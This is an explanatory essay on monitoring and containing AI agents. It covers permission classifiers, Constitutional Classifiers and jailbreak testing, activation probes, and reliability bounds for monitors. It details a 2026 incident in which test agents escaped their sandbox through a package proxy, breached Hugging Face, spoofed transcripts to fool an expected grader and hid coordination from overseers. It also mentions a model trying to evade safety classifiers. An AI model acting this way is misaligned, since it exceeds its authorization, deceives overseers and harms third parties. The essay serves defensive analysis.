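Anthropic argues that auto mode catches more than people do when they click through requests. For many users, the alternative to auto mode is that kind of review or even less. By August, users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In June, nearly half of active users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

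Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a developer who reads every command carefully. In August, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People also tire because Claude Code's manual mode interrupts them constantly, mostly about harmless commands, and designers can change that. When Claude Code instead presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject many of these plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the higher rate suggests that people pay attention when they get fewer, more meaningful questions.

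A fairer test would compare auto mode with a system that asks the user only about doubtful cases. In the branch example, the user could settle the doubt by answering "On the server as well, or only on your computer?", and no classifier can know the answer better than she does. Both products already allow such questions. In OpenAI's example, the user would get three questions per 10,000 actions instead of 720. But those questions arise only after the reviewer has refused something, so the user wouldn't be asked if the reviewer mistook "Clean up the PR" for permission to overwrite the shared history.

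## Constitutional Classifiers: trained filters for a written list of harms

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a narrower purpose than auto mode's classifier, which has to assess any command a developer might run. They are designed to stop Claude, the company's language model, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic writes down what it wants to block and then trains language models to recognize it.

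The classifiers are mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives answers its developers trained it to refuse, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a subject. A beginner trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of little use.

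### From the list to the filter

Anthropic builds and uses the classifiers in five steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
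3. Other steps vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic trains two language models on the examples and on a large pool of harmless text. One classifies what the user writes and the other what Claude writes.
5. When Claude is in use, the input classifier can block a request before Claude answers. The output classifier updates its score after every token and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

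The permitted half of the list helps the classifiers learn to block weapons without blocking chemistry in general.

The output classifier has to decide before the answer is complete. If *y* = 1 means that the whole answer is harmful and *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ are the tokens so far, it estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ).

The user has already read everything before the stop, so the monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work, as with the aircraft's pull-up.

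### The 2025 figures come from two systems

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was impractical to deploy.

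The figures that made the method look practical belong to a later version with a list that covered only chemical weapons.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subjects | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People | Automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% of attacks blocked, compared with 14% without classifiers |
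| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore don't show how well the system with the low refusal rate resists attack. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's longer list, the false-block rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%, which suggests that the low refusal rate was partly due to the narrower list.

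A language model graded how much forbidden detail each answer in the test contained. The most successful participants mainly exploited this grader, by asking harmless-sounding versions of the questions or obtaining very long answers. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug-bounty participant had found one universal jailbreak in the first generation. It does not identify the bug-bounty programme, which may have been a later one.

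Sharma and colleagues also explain why a filter with some misses may still prevent a weapon. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and needs ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

A single miss is enough to leak a secret, but this attacker needs the filter to miss repeatedly. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because once it works on one question, it will probably work on the rest.

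### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through a harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer to look harmless to anyone who had not read the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. Because the drop varied between attacks, the researchers worried that an attacker might find a method that reduces the model's capability even less.

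They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, they then screened exchanges with a classifier that needs less of it and sent only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The final design uses a probe, a small formula applied to the model's internal activity, for this screening. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and a weighted average of its score and a larger classifier's score decides those cases.

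| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost compared with first row | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

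The clearest improvement is that the final system adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in the newer tests, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

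One successful attack is also too few to show that the final system is harder to break than the one before it. Bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak for the earlier system either, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### What Anthropic reports about newer models

The 23.7% compute overhead and the 0.38-point increase in refusals are out of date. The 0.05% figure is more recent, but it comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models with different classifiers.

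Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card (safety report) for a model released in June 2026, describes a different fallback, in which the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when classifiers detect cybersecurity work. A user flagged by mistake then gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none, but a harmful request may still get help from the weaker model.

At the launch of Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic claimed that its cyber classifiers would trigger 85% less often. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, reports that the share of tasks that triggered them on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. These figures don't show whether the classifiers flag fewer harmless requests or miss more harmful ones, since either would make them trigger less often.

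The card also reports that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use at Anthropic. More rarely, it tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task.

### What a written list makes possible

A Constitutional Classifier is as complicated as other language models, and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust. But it has to recognize only a narrow range of harms, which Anthropic has listed in writing. An expert in biology can read the list and object to an entry. A tester can write new questions for each category and measure the miss rate and the false-block rate separately.

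Anthropic did something similar after releasing Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff rewrote the list to permit more harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally blocked harmful content and dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

The list, however, affects the monitor only through training, whereas a spending cap is itself the rule that a monitor applies. The designer uses the list to generate examples, and training on them changes billions of numbers in a model. Only tests can show whether the model learned the distinction the designer meant.

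The classifier covers only the harms on its list, so a filter for weapons will not stop an assistant from revealing a secret or spending money without permission. Anthropic could write lists for those harms too, but no general list can include the agreements that particular people have made.

### Questions with two uses

Some requests about a listed subject have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic set Opus 5's cyber classifiers to allow looking for security flaws in source code but block looking for them in compiled programs. Searching compiled programs is more often an attacker's technique, but people also do it for innocent reasons. The rule is easy to apply because it depends on the kind of file, not the user's purpose.

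Biology has fewer such lines. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In one, the classifier blocked a grant application for research into making a virus more transmissible. Such research can help develop vaccines. Anthropic was more concerned because the work was linked to a military institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians.

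In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The classifiers kept the researcher from using the most capable models, so the work continued on weaker ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that a third project set off no alarm at first, and that Anthropic noticed it partly because the account came through a reseller.

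Anthropic banned the users but, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, admitted that it could not "assert that they intended harm". Most of the evidence that raised suspicion, such as an employer or a disguised account, was outside the text that a classifier reads. A stricter classifier would have blocked more of this work and more of the same work by vaccine researchers.

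### Eleven months without the classifiers

A classifier also has to be running to catch anything. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological-weapons classifiers did not check any traffic from the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual records did not show that the checks were missing.

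Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate testing, and 62 came from neither. A Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), adds that a close reading of those 62 found no clear malicious use. That is reassuring, but the search relied on another language model, which may have missed some high-risk transcripts.

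A better classifier would not have prevented this failure, because the fault was in another part of the trusted base. A simple invariant, that the classifiers check as many exchanges as Claude answers, might have revealed the failure sooner.

### Probes: a simple reader of a complicated input

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. If **a** is the list of activations, **w** the weights and *b* a constant, the probe calculates

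*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Anyone can verify a probe's weighted sum, and engineers value that simplicity in a monitor. But the activations it sums come from the whole language model, and nobody has a theory that explains which combinations of them mean "harmful". The sum is only correlated with harm in the training examples, unlike a pressure difference, which physics connects with flow. An attacker may therefore find text for which the correlation fails.

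A probe also depends on the model it checks. A jailbreak that changes how the model represents a request also changes the probe's input. Anthropic argues, however, that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe by replaying about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about weapons. The probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked much better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, and the attackers could not adapt to it because the exchanges were replayed.

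### A comparison with the model's own refusals

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal harm that its own behaviour misses. They tested 38 activation readers on 15 open models, using 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent or harmless ones looked suspicious.

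A monitor can always catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, so the researchers compared the monitors with the models' refusals at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a model refuses 45 of 1,000 harmless requests and 320 of 1,000 harmful ones. The researchers would set the monitor's threshold so that it also flagged 45 harmless requests, then compare the number of harmful ones it caught with 320. The table gives the median over the 15 models.

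| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe trained on 4,000 examples, at the end of the request | 32% |
| Classifier that counts words and phrases | 24% |
| Classifier using a standard numerical summary of the text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
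| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

The apparent success of activation monitors in the last row may partly reflect the model's own decision about whether to refuse, which already shows in its activations just before it replies. To separate that decision from a judgment about the request, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. They calculated a statistic that is zero if the two models' scores reflect only a shared view of the request, and positive if each score follows its own model's decision. The statistic was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. It was 0.45 for a direct estimate of the model's probability of refusing.

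A monitor that reads the model's decision can still catch more harmful requests than the refusals do, because a model may come close to refusing and then answer. Part of the gain came from the researchers counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. But if a jailbreak makes the model fully willing to answer, the monitor will probably miss the request too.

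Activation probes had one advantage over the models' refusals. With enough training examples, they were much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that merely sounded alarming. But at the threshold that achieved this, one probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4%.

These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. In both studies, a well-trained probe did about as well as a classifier that read the text. Anthropic's probe also covered a narrower subject and kept running while the model wrote its answer, whereas Mishra and colleagues' monitors had to give a result before the answer began. Their study is strong evidence against using a low-compute probe as a general detector of harmful intent, but it leaves open whether a probe can help detect one kind of harm as it appears in an answer.

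### Harm spread over several steps

Some requests are harmful only in combination. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an abstract from a workshop at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes 50 agent tasks in areas such as fraud, harassment and disinformation. Splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts sharply reduced the refusal rate, for example from 50% to 10% for GPT-4o.

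Language models acting as monitors then tried to work out from the parts whether the user meant harm. The best were up to 86% accurate. This figure counts both misses and false blocks as errors, so if half the cases were malicious, a monitor with 86% accuracy could miss between 0% and 28% of them. Adding unrelated harmless steps made the monitors much less accurate, and neither more capable models nor groups of models were reliably better. The models are now old, but their weakness is not the only cause of the difficulty.

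La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove that a monitor reading one message at a time cannot stop every attack without also refusing honest users. Suppose the same question is useful to an honest user but gives an attacker the last missing piece of a harmful plan. A monitor that sees only that question has to treat both users alike, so if it must never let the attacker succeed, it has to refuse the honest user every time.

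Reading only the last ten messages, or any other fixed number, does not solve the problem in general, because the first piece may have come earlier. The monitor needs a memory that it updates after every message and that keeps whatever matters for safety. La Malfa and colleagues call this memory a "watchman". They prove that a system with an exact watchman can prevent every failure and still answer some harmless requests, provided that refusing always prevents further harm.

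The gate for the assistant's daily cap already has such a memory, and it needs to store only one number per recipient. Tracking meaning may take far more memory. La Malfa and colleagues show that an exact monitor can need exponentially many states. For instance, if harm depends on which of 20 pieces of information a user has received, the monitor must distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

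A computer can easily store any one of these combinations as 20 yes-or-no entries, but with so many states to check, the watchman may no longer be simple by Sha's measure. A proof might still cover all the states at once if the rule has a regular structure, as one did for payment totals. A judge must again decide whether each message supplied one of the 20 pieces.

A monitor can record only the activity it sees, and an attacker may use several accounts or several companies' models. In the chikungunya case, which involved a blocked grant application, the users reached Claude through a platform that automatically sent rejected requests to other models with weaker safeguards, so Anthropic's records could not contain those models' answers.

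## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a network boundary that did not hold

"Nothing may leave the test environment" is one of the simplest rules a developer can set for an AI system. A program can enforce it without interpreting a message or working out what a user wanted. OpenAI had a similar rule for its cybersecurity tests, but in July 2026 its agents got around it and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

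In August, OpenAI described the intrusion in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and used language models to search about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact their report, and their investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

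### What was meant to isolate the agents

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must turn into a working attack. The agent proves that it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data stored on the target. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, so it had switched those classifiers off, which made the network boundary much more important.

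Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off space on a shared machine, and could not connect to the internet directly. OpenAI supplied the software packages the agents needed through an internal copy of Artifactory, a program with internet access that fetches packages from outside and stores them.

The rule OpenAI enforced was therefore narrower than "nothing leaves". It only stopped a container from connecting directly to the outside. On 9 July one agent tried to connect directly, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make the connection through it, a route the controls did not cover. Artifactory was part of the trusted base, and the agents found several flaws in it that its makers had not known about.

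### From the first leak to the discovery

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over Artifactory | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover and replaced the installation |
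| 8 July | Reached the internet through the new installation | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security tool flagged unusual requests, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
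| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset made one of its processing servers run the attacker's code. The agents then collected credentials and used them to enter other internal systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models or datasets.

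Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Its account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), begins on 9 July because the agents had first gone through other parties' systems.

OpenAI learned of its own role almost by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

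### Checking settings and checking traffic

A configuration check examines a system's settings. For example, it may confirm that a firewall rule forbids containers from opening outside connections. A traffic check examines what actually crosses the boundary. Suppose *A* is the list of addresses that the test environment may contact. A monitor at the last exit, beyond Artifactory, would allow an outgoing request *r* only if

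destination(*r*) ∈ *A*.

This rule would apply equally to a request from a container and to one that Artifactory made for it. The agents' first successful connection on 8 July was to a public bug-tracking site, a little over three days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. If the bug-tracking site was not on the list, an alarm at that connection would have given OpenAI three days to stop them.

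OpenAI does not say in its report whether anything inspected Artifactory's outgoing traffic. The alerts it describes came from scanning inside the network, Artifactory's failure and unusual identity-related requests. On 12 July the agents used Artifactory to bring in a private 731-megabyte file, and OpenAI mentions no alarm at that point. If a traffic monitor was running, it evidently did not lead anyone to stop the agents.

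A list of permitted addresses would not catch everything, because some sites that supply packages also let people post files, and an agent could send data to one of them. The monitor would then have to decide whether a request was really for a package, which is harder than looking up an address. OpenAI could have kept the simpler rule by copying the necessary packages in beforehand and giving Artifactory no outside connection, but agents could not have installed any package that the staff had forgotten.

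Simple checks could also have revealed activity inside the boundary. The agents communicated through the names of folders they created in Artifactory's package store. Wijk and colleagues found about 1.2 million of these entries, many of them fragments of files. They also found nearly 19 million other entries, and initially thought that fewer than 5% of those came from ordinary use. A monitor could have flagged much of this activity by counting the folders each agent created, without reading their names.

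### Testing the boundary from inside

Settings can also change after somebody checks them, and the system inside the boundary may change them itself. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

The most direct test is to put a harmless program in a container and have it try to get out. After OpenAI replaced the Artifactory installation, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. The cyber tests resumed the next day, and an agent reached the internet about 35 hours after those failures. The three failed attempts could not show that no route existed, just as the tiger teams in Anderson's study could not. Repeated tests are still useful for known routes. The agents had first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, so a daily test of that method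 would have kept raising an alarm until OpenAI closed the route.

Other companies have had similar failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had committed three breaches during misconfigured evaluations. Checking the settings may be enough to find a misconfiguration. But the flaws in Artifactory were in the software, so there could have been a way out even if OpenAI's settings were exactly as intended. An attempt to connect from inside can reveal either kind of fault if the attempt uses the right route.

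### Alerts that did not stop the agents

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, one of OpenAI's monitors flagged the scanning of the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

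OpenAI's security tools had no automatic fallback like Auto GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up by itself. They alerted people, who then had to decide what to do. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials to disable the tool, but a longer delay would have given them more opportunity to try.

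A language model that Hugging Face uses to sort security alerts helped detect the intrusion, which was revealed by connections between several alerts. This is good evidence that a judge can find an attack that nobody described to it in advance. But the agents had already moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

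### Whether reading the messages would have helped

The agents made little effort to disguise their plans from people. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

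Many agents also recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." One asked the others whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and a second agent vetoed this as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that had considered telling a human about any of the misconduct. They found at most six, and none of them told anyone.

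A monitor reading this material would not have had to make very subtle judgments. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. OpenAI also tested auto-review, the model that approves actions in Codex, on some of the agents' runs and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

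These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them about an attack it had already studied, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The report also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. If most alarms were false, staff might well treat the next real one as they treated the alert of 27 June.

OpenAI also says that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weaker evidence, because the agents' task was to write attacks. A classifier that recognizes attacks would flag an agent whether it attacked its assigned target or Hugging Face. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor has to compare the agent's target with the one OpenAI had authorized, and the destination of a connection may identify the agent's target more reliably than the code does.

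Hugging Face had the opposite problem when it asked commercial language models to analyze records of the attack. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI's cyber classifiers also hindered Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI switched the classifiers off for the investigation.

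### A judge that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the targets. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to believe that a language model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag, and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

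This mistaken belief seems to have contributed to the intrusion. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. A language model classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers did not have time to check this classification in detail.

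To deceive the judge they expected, the agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The ones they noticed were all small experiments, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. OpenAI's statement may refer to different runs, since it appears in a discussion of training.

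A monitor that relies on a transcript could miss an attack if an agent changed the transcript more extensively. The agents had to prepare the trick with commands that did appear in the transcript, so a monitor that read the whole transcript might have caught them. A traffic monitor outside the container is harder to fool in this way, because the real request has to pass through it whatever the transcript shows.

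### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents had worked and shut down the research model behind most of the attack. Its August report also describes broader changes, some of which it was still developing:

- Technical controls forbid high-risk tests from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. They may use only a store of cached internet content, and only for specific tasks.
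- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one layer of network restrictions around the machine and a separate one around the wider cluster.
- Monitors look for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic on the connections that remain, and automated programs regularly test whether the controls work.
- Language models read the reasoning and actions of agents in frontier training and tests. OpenAI aims to extend this to every use of a model that has tools.

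OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under that rule, the doubt on 27 June would have been a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published these plans, an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter.

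## When monitor and model fail together

OpenAI now surrounds its agents with several layers of protection. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that if one layer fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail in different cases.

Suppose two programs check the same inputs, and each fails on one in 1,000. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail together on one input in a million. But suppose 10% of the inputs are hard, and each program fails on 1% of the hard ones and never on the others. Each still fails on one in 1,000 overall, but the share on which both fail is

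0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵,

which is ten times as high. Neither program influences the other. They fail together because the same inputs are hard for both.

In general, if *p*_A and *p*_B are the average failure rates and θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates on each particular input, the rate of joint failure is

*p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite experiments showing that engineers cannot assume separately developed programs fail independently. They add that the covariance is usually unknown and hard to estimate.

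### The possibly perfect monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities after all. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system does much less, does not depend on software, and is simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

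They call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it is in use. Engineers can't be certain of this, so they estimate the probability that it is false. The argument then has four steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect secondary system never fails, so this can happen only if the secondary system is imperfect.
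3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary one does.
4. The secondary system either has a fault or it doesn't, and this is the same on every demand. Knowing that it has one says nothing about whether the primary system will fail on the next demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(monitor is not perfect).

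If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The second factor is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could ever make it fail, not its miss rate. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for aircraft monitors, using the main system's failure rate per hour instead of per demand.

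The bound assumes that nothing can make both systems fail at once. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, yet the system still counted it as working.

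Littlewood and Rushby allow for such shared causes by adding a term *C*. They suggest a value of 10⁻⁵, which is also the recommended limit for this kind of fault in British civil nuclear systems. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the monitor were a hundred times less likely to be imperfect, the total would fall only to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because the shared causes would remain.

The term *C* also covers the possibility that engineers who see the main system fail in testing may doubt that anyone understood the requirements, and so trust the monitor less. A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids assuming that the two estimates are independent. Littlewood and Rushby quote its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the main system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection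 is below one in 10,000. They can then be 85% confident that the whole system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

A monitor must check the right condition as well as work correctly. In 1997 the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. As its designers had specified, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

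Simplicity makes a claim of perfection believable, because engineers can prove that a small device does what it should in every state. The proof covers hard inputs as well as easy ones, so it no longer matters whether the same inputs are hard for both the monitor and the model. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a monitor that has been proved correct and thoroughly tested. If the monitor fails even once during the final tests, it is not perfect, and the engineers have to replace it.

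### Why the bound gives a large model no credit

Nobody can make this claim for a language model used as a judge. Auto mode's classifier and the Constitutional Classifiers have both let harmful cases through, and one miss is enough to show that a monitor is imperfect. The second factor is therefore 1, and the bound becomes

10⁻³ × 1 = 10⁻³,

which is the failure rate of the agent with no monitor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" monitor, but a judge that misses several harms in 100 is not close to perfect either.

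The judge may still be useful. The bound assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the main system does, which is far too pessimistic for a judge that catches most harms. But its developers can't use the bound to demonstrate the benefit, so they have to measure how often the agent and the judge fail together.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and its judge missed 5% of the harms in a test. Multiplying gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 missed harms in a million actions. But the test may have contained two kinds of harm:

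| Harms in the test | Number | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would recognize them | 940 | 20 (2%) |
| The agent would not recognize them | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **50 (5%)** |

If the agent avoids the harms it recognizes, the ones that actually occur all come from the second row. The judge misses half of those, so the rate is

10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴,

or 500 missed harms in a million actions. The judge still halves the harm, but it lets through ten times as much as the 5% figure suggested.

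A judge with a worse score could then be the better choice. If another judge missed 20% of each kind of harm, its average miss rate would be four times as high, but only 200 harms would get through in a million actions.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

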